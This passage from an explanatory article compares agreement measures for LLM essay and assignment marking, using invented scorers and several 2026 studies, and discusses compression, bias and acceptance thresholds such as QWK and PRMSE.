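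Moving marks towards the middle of the scale can lower RMSE, however. If someone moved each of the erratic scorer's marks a third of the way towards 3.5, its RMSE would fall from 0.98 to 0.90 and its correlation would stay at 0.67. Its mean absolute error would rise to 0.65, because it would no longer match any score exactly, and the best essays would get 5.2 instead of 6. A developer who tunes an imperfect model to minimise squared error will therefore tend to get marks that bunch in the middle.

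Both error measures depend on the scale. Half a point is a lot on a scale from 0 to 2 and very little on a scale from 0 to 100, so some researchers divide mean absolute error by the length of the scale. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) does this for six GPT and Llama models. On 1,783 essays from set 1 of the 2012 contest, Llama 3 correlated at 0.57 with the first human rater and GPT-5 mini at 0.34. But their normalised errors were almost the same, at 0.25 and 0.24, or about one and a quarter points on the scale from 1 to 6. The two human raters differed by 0.07 on average, about a third of a point.

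Of the three measures, only bias shows whether a model marks higher or lower than humans do. It is also the easiest problem to fix, if it is consistent. Averaging several runs of the same model won't fix it. Sunkavalli found that repeated scoring makes a model's marks more stable but no closer to human marks.

A bias near zero doesn't prove that a model scores accurately either. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 1,000 ASAP 2.0 essays. One of them, Kimi-K2.6, overmarked weak essays and undermarked strong ones, but these errors cancelled out to give a bias of −0.01.

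### Plotting the differences

Bland and Altman suggested replacing the correlation with a plot. Each essay is a point, with the average of the two scores on the horizontal axis and the model's score minus the human's on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the bias. Two more lines, the limits of agreement, lie 1.96 standard deviations of the differences above and below it. If the differences are normally distributed, about 95% of them should fall between these limits.

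For the breathing meters, the bias was only −2.1 litres a minute, but Bland and Altman's limits of agreement, two standard deviations either side of the bias, ran from about −80 to +76. They called that unacceptable for clinical use, despite the correlation of 0.94, and advised deciding in advance how large a difference would be tolerable.

Limits of agreement suit a 100-mark scale better than a six-point one. The erratic scorer's limits are −1.92 and +1.92, but 24 of its 100 essays lie outside them because its differences are all 0 or 2 points. Counting the differences of each size is safer on a short scale. Many essays will also land on the same spot in the plot, so each dot should show how many essays it represents.

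Compression appears in a Bland–Altman plot as a downward slope. The compressed scorer's dots start at a difference of +2, where the average of the two scores is 2, and fall to −2, where the average is 5. The harsh scorer's dots form a nearly flat line at −1. The erratic scorer's dots are at +2, 0 and −2, with no slope. A scatterplot of one score against the other can hide compression. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) gives an example in which one rater overestimated low values and underestimated high ones. The pattern was visible in the Bland–Altman plot but not in the scatterplot, and the Spearman correlation was 0.94.

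Essay-scoring papers more often put the human score on the horizontal axis instead of the average. This plot shows what happens to the essays that people score 1 or 6, which a teacher is likely to ask about. The table gives the average error at each human score.

| Human score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | +2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Harsh | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
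| Erratic | 0 | +0.8 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Constant | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The compressed scorer's errors run from positive to negative, as expected. Most of the erratic scorer's errors do too, although its scores aren't compressed at all.

### Rater error can look like compression

The erratic scorer's pattern is a statistical artefact. Some of the essays that a rater scored 6 deserved a 5 but were read generously, so an independent second score will tend to be lower. Some of the essays scored 1 were read harshly, so a second score will tend to be higher. The second human rater in the invented set shows the same slope. For each extra point the first rater gives, her score minus his falls by an average of 0.14.

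A perfect model would have that slope too. If raters' errors are random and the model gives every essay its true score, the slope is minus the share of the variance in human scores that comes from error, here −0.20/1.45 = −0.14. The slope would be much steeper with less consistent markers. If two markers' scores correlate at only 0.47, a perfect model would seem to undermark an essay that a marker placed 20 marks above the average by more than 10 marks.

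Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, used blood pressure readings from the arm and the finger to show how much the choice of axis matters when plotting the difference between two methods. The difference, finger minus arm, had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading, +0.44 with the finger reading and +0.17 with the average of the two. It therefore seemed to shrink or grow as blood pressure rose, depending on the axis. Bland and Altman recommended the average because it produces no slope when the two methods have the same spread.

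That condition matters for essays because human scores contain rater error, which adds to their spread. A model that gave true scores would have a narrower spread, and so a downward slope even in a Bland–Altman plot. Its standard deviation would be the human standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the human–human correlation. That is 93% of the human spread for the invented raters, but only 69% for two markers who correlate at 0.47. An evaluator comparing the two spreads should allow for this difference before calling the model's scores compressed.

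If each essay has two human scores, the evaluator can avoid this problem by grouping the essays by the first rater's score and calculating the model's error from the second rater's. An overly generous score from the first rater then no longer counts against the model, and any remaining slope is not due to the first rater's mistakes. This works only if the raters scored independently.

### Compression in recent studies

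Rangel and Davalos found more compression than rater error alone would produce. The median model's scores had 0.62 times the spread of the human scores. They cite a human–human QWK of 0.745 for the same collection. If that is a fair guide to rater error, a perfect model's scores would have about 0.86 times the human spread. On average, the models gave 4.0 to essays that people scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1.

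Subtracting a constant can't fix this. Stretching the scores can help, but it can't separate good essays from excellent ones if the model gave both a 4. Rangel and Davalos used human-scored essays to redraw the boundaries between scores, and found that this helped a single model only a little because its whole-number scores left few places to put a boundary.

University marks show a similar pattern. In the most recent example, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words from a UK university. Each model marked seven criteria, which the researchers combined into an overall mark out of 100. They tested four conditions: the rubric alone with a new chat for each essay, the rubric alone with all the essays in one chat, the rubric with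 some human marks, and the rubric with some human marks and feedback.

The models' average overall marks were fairly close to the human average of 66.1, ranging from 3.6 marks lower to 7.3 higher. Their average marks on single criteria differed more, from 8 marks too low for presentation to 16 too high for content. The 8-mark shortfall came from ChatGPT-4o in a condition where its overall average was only 1.2 marks above the human one, because its errors on different criteria largely cancelled out. For individual essays, the errors in the overall mark ranged from 24 marks too low to 21 too high.

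In every condition, every model's marks also varied less than the human markers' did, with a standard deviation 1.5 to 4.5 marks smaller for the overall mark. Marking all the essays in one chat produced the narrowest spreads and the highest averages. Kay and colleagues could only speculate about why.

They also estimated that the models' mark rose by only 0.04 for each extra mark from the human. An essay that the human gave 50 would get about 16 marks more from the models, and one that the human gave 80 would get about 13 fewer.

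Each essay had a single human marker, so some of this comes from rater error. Kay and colleagues recommend using a consensus mark in future. Choosing essays to cover a wide range of human marks probably also exaggerated the compression a little, since even a second human marker's marks would look somewhat compressed on such a sample. But neither effect comes close to explaining a slope of 0.04.

Compression doesn't fully explain the slope of 0.04 either. On single criteria, the models kept between 28% and 76% of the human spread. If they had ordered the essays as the human did, the slope would have been between 0.28 and 0.76. Taken at face value, 0.04 means that the models' marks varied, but mostly not in line with the human marks. That is a more serious problem than compression, because rescaling the marks would not fix it. Kay and colleagues' interpretation that LLMs may broadly recognise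 better and weaker essays therefore seems generous.

*Comparing English Essay Scoring*, presented at the American Educational Research Association's 2026 meeting, found a stronger relationship in a larger sample of 1,244 essays by learners of English from a Cambridge collection. ChatGPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.58 with the human scores, and the intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency among raters, was 0.54. A Bland–Altman analysis showed systematic differences, particularly at the extremes of the scale, where compression affects scores most.

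Mathew and colleagues looked at what the essays with the largest scoring errors had in common. The low-scoring essays that models overrated were often readable but short and underdeveloped, and the models tended to give them credit for addressing the task. Essays with top human scores often contained small spelling or grammar mistakes, which the models penalized and the human raters seemed to overlook. Mathew and colleagues say current data sets can't be used to test whether people are more tolerant of such mistakes in well-developed essays.

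In their plots, errors fall from positive to negative as the human score rises, but that score comes from the same rater they use to calculate the error. The two raters on set 1 correlated at 0.72, so even a perfect model's errors would have a slope of about −0.28 on those essays. They repeated the plot with the second rater and got similar results, but this doesn't remove the artefact, because the second rater's errors then appear on both axes.

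Compression can also produce a link between scoring error and essay length. Short essays mostly get low human scores, so any compressed scorer will overrate them even if it ignores length. Rangel and Davalos found that the median model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 too low. Length had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the human scores but only 0.42 with the median model's. Models may therefore favour longer essays, as the Cambridge-led psychology study found, but less than people do. Comparing the errors on short and long essays with the same human score would help to separate an effect of length from compression.

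## Why the metrics rank the same scorers differently

None of the four hypothetical models is best on every measure. Here are their results on the same 100 essays, with the best model on each measure in the last column.

| Measure | Compressed | Harsh | Erratic | Constant | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60% | 5% | 76% | 30% | Erratic |
| Within-one agreement | 90% | 100% | 76% | 75% | Harsh |
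| Same pass/fail result (pass mark 4) | 100% | 70% | 76% | 50% | Compressed |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | 0.43 | −0.18 | 0.69 | 0 | Erratic |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0 | Erratic |
| QWK | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0 | Harsh |
| Pearson correlation | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.67 | undefined | Harsh |
| Spearman correlation | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.58 | undefined | Harsh |
| Mean absolute error | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 1.00 | Erratic |
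| Mean squared error | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.70 | Compressed |
| Bias | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | +0.50 | Compressed and erratic |

A company selling the compressed, harsh or erratic scorer could truthfully advertise it as the most accurate of the four by choosing which metric to report. Even the constant scorer beats the harsh one on exact agreement, unweighted kappa and bias.

### How bad is a two-point miss?

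Four of these measures depend only on how many essays a scorer misses and by how much.

| Scorer | Missed at all | Missed by more than one point | Missed by more than two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Harsh | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Constant | 70 | 25 | 5 |

Exact agreement uses only the "missed at all" column, and within-one agreement uses only the next column. Mean absolute error adds up all three columns and divides by the number of essays. For the compressed scorer, that is (40 + 10) / 100 = 0.50. Adding the columns gives the total error in points because a two-point miss appears in two columns and a three-point miss in three. Mean squared error multiplies the columns by 1, 3 and 5 before adding them, so a two-point miss counts as 1 + 3 = 4 and a three-point miss as 1 + 3 + 5 = 9.

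The erratic scorer misses the human score on 16 fewer essays than the compressed scorer but makes 14 more two-point misses. It ranks narrowly ahead when the columns count equally, but clearly behind when two-point misses count extra.

A school could choose a scorer by asking its teachers how many times as bad a two-point miss is as a one-point miss. If a one-point miss has a penalty of 1 and a two-point miss has a penalty of w, the total penalty is 30 + 10w for the compressed scorer, 95 for the harsh one and 24w for the erratic one. The erratic scorer is the best choice when w is below about 2.1, the compressed scorer when w is between 2.1 and 6.5, and the harsh scorer when w is above 6.5. Exact agreement corresponds to a w of 1, mean absolute error to 2 and mean squared error to 4. Within-one agreement ignores one-point misses, which is like making w very large.

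Correlation and QWK don't fit on this scale of penalties. The harsh scorer leads on both. Correlation ignores its steady bias, and QWK measures squared error relative to what chance would produce, which favours the harsh scorer over the compressed one. Compression reduces the compressed scorer's squared error but also lowers its QWK.

### The same scorers with a different class

The ranking can also change when the same scorers grade different essays. Suppose the next 100 essays are more alike, and the human gives a 2 to 10 of them, a 3 to 40, a 4 to 40 and a 5 to 10. Each scorer grades as before, so the erratic scorer still matches the human on 80% of the 3s and 4s and 60% of the 2s and 5s.

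| Scorer | Exact | Within one | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 80% | 100% | 0.78 |
| Harsh | 0% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Erratic | 76% | 76% | 0.34 |
| Constant | 40% | 90% | 0 |

The compressed scorer has moved from second to first on exact agreement and from third to first on QWK, because this class has no very weak or very strong essays for it to get badly wrong. The erratic scorer makes as many mistakes as before, but its QWK has halved because these essays are more alike. Its within-one agreement is now lower than that of a scorer that gives every essay a 4.

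### Three models at three universities

The psychology study by Corsi and colleagues, published in October 2026, contains real examples of these reversals. The researchers had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 assignments from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan University (Manchester Met). They used 153 to choose a prompt for each model and estimate corrections, then calculated results on the other 608. Of these, 106 came from Cambridge, 138 from Nottingham and 364 from Manchester Met.

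UK university marks run from 0 to 100, but these departments allow only certain numbers. In the upper-second class, which covers 60 to 69, a marker can give only 62, 65 or 68. Corsi and colleagues counted two scores as within range if they were at most three marks apart, and as in band agreement if they fell in the same degree class. If the human gave an essay 65, a model could therefore give it 62, 65 or 68 and still be within range.

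The weighted average in the table combines the three models' marks, giving more weight to the models that had been more accurate at that university on the 153 assignments.

| University | Scorer | Exact | Within three | Band | QWK | Spearman | Mean absolute error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Claude | 14.2% | 37.7% | 54.7% | .493 | .631 | 6.3 | −4.2 |
| | Gemini | 31.1% | 49.1% | 62.3% | .484 | .579 | 5.1 | −1.1 |
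| | GPT | 32.1% | 49.1% | 58.5% | .609 | .671 | 5.0 | −2.6 |
| | Weighted average | 9.4% | 50.9% | 63.2% | .607 | .678 | 5.2 | −2.5 |
| Nottingham | Claude | 17.4% | 37.0% | 47.8% | .409 | .456 | 5.9 | −3.7 |
| | Gemini | 21.0% | 44.9% | 56.5% | .378 | .436 | 5.1 | −0.8 |
| | GPT | 17.4% | 38.4% | 47.8% | .345 | .430 | 5.7 | −2.9 |
| | Weighted average | 7.2% | 40.6% | 52.9% | .420 | .481 | 5.2 | −2.3 |
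| Manchester Met | Claude | 15.1% | 28.6% | 36.8% | .334 | .433 | 8.3 | −3.4 |
| | Gemini | 10.2% | 25.5% | 34.3% | .318 | .351 | 8.6 | −1.8 |
| | GPT | 11.5% | 26.4% | 35.4% | .282 | .336 | 8.5 | −2.8 |
| | Weighted average | 4.4% | 25.3% | 34.9% | .344 | .390 | 8.3 | −2.7 |

At Nottingham, Gemini matches the human mark exactly on 5 more assignments than Claude, comes within three marks on 11 more, and matches the degree class on 12 more. It also does better on mean error, but Claude leads on QWK and Spearman correlation.

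Consistent bias explains most of the difference in rankings. Claude's marks were 3.7 points too low on average, which is more than one step on the permitted scale and enough to push many marks out of range or into a lower class. Its root mean squared error was 7.6 marks and Gemini's was 6.7, but if we subtract each model's squared bias from its mean squared error and take the square root, both are between 6.6 and 6.7. A university willing to add a few marks to each of Claude's scores would have little reason to prefer Gemini.

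Claude's lead on QWK is also little reason to prefer it. The lead is only 0.031 on 138 assignments, which could easily be chance. When Corsi and colleagues compared the weighted average with the best single model at Nottingham, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in QWK ran from −0.043 to 0.072.

Compression produces a different reversal at Cambridge. Gemini gave the same degree class as the human more often than GPT did, but its QWK was far lower (.484 against .609). The spread of Gemini's marks was only 0.46 times that of the human marks, the most severe compression in the study. Just over half the Cambridge assignments were upper seconds, so a model that put most of its marks in or near that class would often match the human class, even if it could not reliably identify which essays deserved a first.

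At Manchester Met the measures mostly agree. Claude beats Gemini and GPT on everything except bias.

### An average that no marker could award

At Cambridge, the weighted average has the highest band agreement of any method but the lowest exact agreement. It matched the human mark on 10 of the 106 assignments, while GPT on its own matched it on 34.

The 9.4% figure is low because Corsi and colleagues did not round the averages to permitted marks. They warn in their supplement that exact agreement is not comparable between averages and single models. If the three models gave 62, 65 and 65, the average would be about 64, which Cambridge markers cannot award. Because the models' weights differ, the weighted average will usually be a permitted mark only when all three models agree. The median, or middle mark, is always permitted, and it matched the human mark on 27.4% of assignments. Combining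 the models made little difference to their accuracy, although the 9.4% taken at face value suggests a large drop.

### Matching degree classes about half the time

The same project had already published its main results in May 2026, in OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*. That report gave the combined models' band agreement, average difference, QWK and Spearman correlation at each university. The staff and students consulted thought band agreement was more meaningful than correlation, though they accepted that it could hide differences within a class. Band agreement was also the figure that reached the public, in the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, which began by saying that AI had matched the human degree classification "around half the time".

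Band agreement depends heavily on how many assignments fall in the most common class. Among the 608 test assignments, 53% of those from Cambridge and 36% of those from Manchester Met were upper seconds, so a scorer that gave every assignment a 65 would have had those same rates of band agreement. The weighted average of three leading models had 63.2% at Cambridge, ten percentage points better than the constant mark, and 34.9% at Manchester Met, slightly worse than it.

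The models' marks still distinguished better Manchester Met assignments from worse ones to some extent. The weighted average had a QWK of .344 and a rank correlation of .390, whereas a constant mark would have a QWK of 0 and no rank correlation. Band agreement hides this because the models so often put work in the wrong class. It makes the models look worse than QWK does here, but makes Gemini look better at Cambridge.

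OpRaise's figures for agreement among the three models depend just as much on the choice of measure. The intraclass correlation was 0.91, which the report called excellent, but all three models gave the same degree class for only 56% of submissions. The 0.91 is also the reliability of the three models' average mark, and Corsi and colleagues give 0.776 as the equivalent for a single model.

### Shifting and stretching the marks

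Since the models' errors followed a pattern, Corsi and colleagues tried to correct them afterwards. They worked out two corrections on the 153 assignments set aside earlier, then applied them unchanged to the 608 test assignments. The first added a fixed amount to every mark a model gave, which was 3.9 for Claude. The second also stretched the marks away from their average until their mean and spread matched those of the human marks. Here are Claude's results for all three universities combined.

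| Claude's marks | QWK | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| As awarded | .393 | 7.39 |
| Shifted | .459 | 6.71 |
| Shifted and stretched | .491 | 7.58 |

Shifting the marks improved both QWK and the average error. Stretching them raised QWK further but increased the average error by 0.87 marks, leaving it higher than before any correction. The stretched marks therefore rank best of the three versions by QWK but worst by average error. The trade-off was steeper for the weighted average of the models, where stretching added 0.043 to QWK and 1.15 marks to the error.

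To see why, suppose that a model has no bias, that its marks correlate at r with the human marks, and that its spread is k times the human spread. The formulas for QWK and squared error then become:

QWK = 2kr / (1 + k²)

Mean squared error = (1 + k² − 2kr) × variance of the human marks

QWK is highest when k = 1, meaning the model's marks have the same spread as the human's. Squared error is lowest when k = r. Between those values, stretching the marks further raises both QWK and squared error. The next table shows this for a correlation of 0.5, which is close to Claude's, and human marks with a standard deviation of 10.

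| Model's spread ÷ human spread | QWK | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (everyone gets the average) | 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 9.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 8.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.48 | 9.0 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 10.0 |

At a correlation of 0.50, a model whose scores are spread as widely as the human scores has the same squared error as a scorer that gives every essay the average mark. The model's QWK is 0.50, and the constant scorer's is 0. Stretching a model's scores to match the human spread adds no information about which essays are better. When the model wrongly places a good essay below average, stretching moves its score even further from the mark it deserves.

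The shifted marks are closer to the human mark for a typical student. But they contain too few firsts and fails, so a university that used them to award degrees would change the distribution of its results. The stretched marks restore that distribution, though many of the firsts would go to the wrong students.

Corsi and colleagues also tried warning the models in the prompt that LLMs tend to bunch their marks in the middle, and asking them to use the full scale. The warning improved no model on the size or direction of its errors. But by the arithmetic above, a model with a modest correlation would probably make larger errors on average if it spread its marks more widely, so these errors are a poor test of whether the warning widened the spread. The researchers also chose each model's prompt by its root mean squared error, for sensible reasons such as stability in small samples, but that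 choice may have favoured prompts that produced bunched marks.

### Equal error, unequal QWK

The weighted average was off by a mean of 5.2 marks at both Cambridge and Nottingham, but its QWK was .607 at Cambridge and .420 at Nottingham.

An error of 5.2 marks is a weaker result at Nottingham than at Cambridge because the human marks varied less there, with a standard deviation of 7.0 compared with 9.0. Giving every assignment its university's average mark would produce root mean squared errors equal to those standard deviations. Compared with that baseline, the models reduced the error from 9.0 to 7.3 at Cambridge, cutting the squared error by about a third, but only from 7.0 to 6.7 at Nottingham, a cut of less than a tenth. In marks, the models were about as accurate at Nottingham as at Cambridge, but most of their accuracy at Nottingham came from the students' marks being close together.

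Corsi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by separating the effect of the grade mix from the effect of accuracy within each degree class. Nottingham had fewer of the very high and very low marks that the models get most wrong, which lowered its mean error by 0.72 marks compared with Cambridge. But the models were less accurate within each class at Nottingham, which raised its mean error by 0.78 marks and almost cancelled out the first effect.

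The October figures don't support the explanation the University of Cambridge gave in May for the differences between universities. It said the researchers suspected the range of grades, which it reported was narrowest at Cambridge. In the October figures, Nottingham's range was the narrowest, and the mix of grades explained only about 12% of the gap in mean error between Cambridge and Manchester Met. The rest came from differences in accuracy within degree classes. The study doesn't show whether the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking caused those differences.

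Part of the gap in QWK probably also comes from how Corsi and colleagues calculated it. They measured the distance between two marks by their positions in the list of marks that occurred, not by the difference in points. Permitted marks are sparse at the top and bottom of the Cambridge and Nottingham scales, so a miss of many points there can span only a few positions. For Gemini at Cambridge, the published error, bias and spread imply a QWK of about 0.43 when distance is measured in points, compared with the reported 0.484. For Claude at Nottingham, where fewer marks lie at the extremes, the same calculation gives 0.40, close to the reported 0.409.

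### Other studies where the measure decides

The sharpest reversal in recent work comes from physics. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 55 scripts from Durham University, each made up of five essays of about 300 words. Five people had each marked every script. The researchers compared the average of the models' marks with the average of the human marks.

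| Prompt | Mean absolute error | Spearman | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark scheme | 13.42 | .088 | .019 |
| Mark scheme | 12.86 | −.044 | .002 |
| Mark scheme and five marked example scripts | 3.16 | .034 | .066 |

Two human markers differed by 6.84 marks on average. Adding the examples cut the models' mean error from about twice a human marker's to less than a human marker's. But the examples did not change how well the models ranked the scripts, and the models were never measurably better than chance at telling a good script from a poor one. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly taught the models where marks usually fall.

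The human markers hardly agreed on the order of the scripts either, with an average correlation of 0.054, so averaging five of their marks cancels most of the differences between scripts. By a rough calculation, these averages would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 marks, and giving every script the overall average would miss by only about 2.3, less than the models' 3.16. The 3.16 also isn't directly comparable with the 6.84, because it is the gap between the average of five models and the average of five people, while the 6.84 is the gap between one person and another. Perelman found much the same mismatch in the 2012 contest. With human marks this inconsistent, neither the low correlations nor the low error shows whether the models judged physics essays well.

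Yeadon and colleagues also produced the opposite pattern, in which marks were very inaccurate but in roughly the right order. They had the models mark 1,151 short physics questions, first with no reference solution and then with a deliberately wrong one. The wrong solution raised the average error from 0.127 to 0.316 of the available marks but lowered the Spearman correlation only from .849 to .772.

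The two prompts that Kucia and colleagues compared provide a less dramatic example. For grammar in the ELLIPSE essays, Llama 3.1 70B had a higher QWK with the short prompt (.203 against .163). With the full rubric, it had higher exact agreement (12.5% against 7.3%), a smaller mean error (0.95 against 1.06) and slightly less bias. The published averages and spreads imply that the model's scores correlated with the human ones at about 0.5 under both prompts. The full rubric mainly narrowed the spread of the model's scores, from 0.54 to 0.37, which lowers QWK. Kucia and colleagues treat QWK as their main measure and generally recommend short prompts for trait scoring. For grammar, a teacher who cared about getting the score right would choose the full rubric, although scores under both prompts were about a point too harsh.

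The reversal sometimes disappears when a system improves. *Specialists or Generalists?*, a January 2026 paper, compared one LLM grader with a team of LLM graders working together. Without scored examples in the prompt, the team had higher QWK (0.592 against 0.566) but lower exact agreement (47.6% against 49.1%). With examples, the team scored higher on both measures.

### Why reviewers can't pool the figures

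These reversals make it hard to summarise research on LLM scoring as a whole. In summarising their 65 studies, Li and colleagues decided against calculating an average or a median. For each study, they recorded QWK if it was reported, otherwise Pearson correlation, or Spearman if neither was available. This gave QWK for 38 studies, ranging from 0.00 to 0.97, and correlations for 22, ranging from 0.05 to 0.91. The other five used different measures, such as intraclass correlation or root mean squared error.

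The correlations were somewhat higher than the QWKs, with many between 0.50 and 0.80. Li and colleagues expected this, because a study that reports correlation tends to look better than one that reports QWK. But their rule also put different studies in the two groups, so readers can't tell from the ranges how much of the difference comes from the measure and how much from the models or essays.

Ranking the studies by their coefficients would be no safer than averaging them. Suppose three research teams each test one of the imaginary models on the same 100 essays and calculate their figures correctly. If the first team reports a correlation of 0.83 for the compressed scorer, the second a QWK of 0.74 for the harsh scorer and the third an unweighted kappa of 0.69 for the erratic scorer, the compressed scorer seems best. If the first team reports QWK instead and the second reports correlation,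 the figures become 0.59, 0.99 and 0.69, and the compressed scorer seems worst.

A reviewer could convert a Pearson correlation into QWK if the study also gave the mean and standard deviation of both sets of scores. Exact agreement can't be calculated from these statistics. Li and colleagues recorded only QWK when a study reported both, so their synthesis can't show how often LLMs give an essay the same score as a person.

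Even with a single measure, one figure per study would hide much of the variation in its results. In one of the studies Li and colleagues collected, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the essays. In another, the correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.83 across models. Some researchers published every result and others only their best. Li and colleagues suggest that computer scientists, who often aim to optimise a model, may be more likely to report the best case, while researchers in language and education tend to report results more fully. Two teams that tested the same models on the same essays could therefore publish very different figures without either making a mistake.

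## Deciding how much agreement is enough

Unlike a reviewer summarising 65 studies, a school knows how it will use the scores. A two-point scoring error on a practice draft may confuse a pupil for a week, but the same error in an exam can lose them a university place. How the scores will be used determines which errors do harm, and therefore which measure to look at first.

### Matching the measure to the use

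| Use | Error that does harm | Measure to look at first |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on practice drafts | A miss large enough to mislead the pupil | Within-one agreement and the number of larger misses |
| Ranking applicants | Essays in the wrong order near the cutoff | Rank correlation and the overlap between the model's and the human's selections |
| Pass mark | Wrong passes and wrong fails | A pass/fail table at the actual pass mark |
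| Degree class | Marks on the wrong side of a class boundary | Band agreement and the full table of classes |
| Second check on human marking | Missed mistakes and false alarms | How often a rereading changes the marks that the model flags |
| School average | A steady lean in one direction | Bias |

If pupils submit a second draft, the change between the two scores matters more to them than either score. A steady bias cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, but random variation doesn't. The school should therefore also have the model score some drafts twice without any changes, to see how much the scores vary.

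A degree class usually rests on many marks, so random errors partly cancel, but a bias of three or four marks remains in the final result. Likewise, the erratic scorer gets a school's average right, while the harsh scorer puts it almost a point too low.

A model used only to check human marking still has to agree well with good markers. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) warns that a weak model will miss doubtful human marks and send sound ones for rereading. One way to test the model is to have an experienced marker reread some flagged and some unflagged essays without knowing which are which. If the marks change equally often in both groups, the flags don't help find doubtful marks.

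### A one-point miss at the pass mark

Suppose two new models score the 100 invented essays, and each misses 20 of them by one point. Model A confuses 3s with 4s, and model B confuses 4s with 5s.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Ten 3s scored 4, ten 4s scored 3 | Ten 4s scored 5, ten 5s scored 4 |
| Exact agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Within-one agreement | 100% | 100% |
| QWK | 0.93 | 0.93 |
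| Mean absolute error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong results with a pass mark of 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong results with a pass mark of 5 | 0 | 20 |

With a pass mark of 5, model A's misses in the middle of the scale don't change any pupil's result. Model B fails ten of the 20 pupils who should pass and passes ten who should fail, so its pass rate is still correct, at 20%. The five general measures don't distinguish between the two models, so a school with a pass mark has to count wrong passes and wrong fails at that mark. It should also collect extra human scores for essays close to the pass mark.

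### The 2012 thresholds

The best-known acceptance rules come from a 2012 paper by David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer. (He is not the Williamson who wrote Ofqual's working paper.) As *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* restates them, there are three:

- QWK or correlation between model and human scores of at least 0.70
- a drop of less than 0.10 from the human–human figure
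- a standardised mean difference of less than 0.15 in either direction.

The standardised mean difference is the bias divided by a standard deviation, which makes it comparable across scales:

Standardised mean difference = (average model score − average human score) / standard deviation

Some evaluators divide the difference in mean scores by the standard deviation of the human scores. Others divide by a pooled standard deviation, which is the square root of the average of the human and model variances. The choice matters when the model's scores vary much less than the human scores. For the constant scorer, which gives every essay the same score, the result is 0.42 with the human standard deviation and 0.59 with the pooled one.

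The threshold is 0.70 because 0.70 squared is 0.49, so a model with that correlation accounts for about half the variance in the human scores. This threshold is a statistical convention with no direct link to what happens to pupils. Even after the best possible rescaling, the model's root mean squared error is still 71% of what it would be if every essay were given the average human score.

The limit on the drop excludes a model that reaches 0.70 on essays where two people reach 0.85. A model with biased scores can pass the other two rules but fail the limit on the mean difference. On the invented essays, 0.15 of a standard deviation is 0.18 points, the same mean difference as scoring 18 essays in 100 one point too low and the rest correctly.

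| Scorer | QWK | Drop from the human–human QWK | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Harsh | 0.74 | 0.13 | −0.79 |
| Erratic | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.86 | +0.42 |

Every scorer fails at least two of the three rules. The harsh scorer would pass all three if someone added a point to each of its marks.

Joanna Williamson, in the Ofqual paper, points out that the 2012 limits were meant for a system that checks human marks or contributes a score alongside them. The 2012 paper says that stricter criteria may be advisable for a sole marker. A company that cites 0.70 to justify using an LLM as the sole marker is therefore applying the figure outside its intended use.

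### Later criticism and revision

*Exploration* mentions a test question on which a scoring system had a QWK of 0.86 and a mean difference of 0.01, both well within acceptable limits. But its PRMSE was only 0.25, which means it predicted the true scores poorly.

The same researchers then degraded a good system's scores on one writing question, using data from 11,532 pupils who took an English proficiency test. They checked how often pupils' final performance levels still matched the levels based on human scores. On the shortest version of the test, where the question carried about 9% of the marks, the levels matched for 98.8% of pupils with the original automated scores. Shifting those scores by more than half a standard deviation of the true scores cut this to 92.2%, although QWK was still 0.78. Stretching the scores lowered PRMSE by about as much as the shift did, but the levels still matched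 for 98.7% of pupils. Neither QWK nor PRMSE predicted the effect on pupils' levels, so it is worth calculating that effect directly.

ETS's guidance now treats thresholds as checkpoints that prompt a closer look, rather than as one set of limits for every test. It recommends setting them according to how much the case for the scores depends on agreement with human raters, how the scores will be used, and how much damage errors could do. PRMSE is the preferred measure where the data allow it. With a PRMSE above 0.95, automated scores can mostly replace human ones. Below 0.70, there is little support for using automated scores except in unusual, low-stakes cases.

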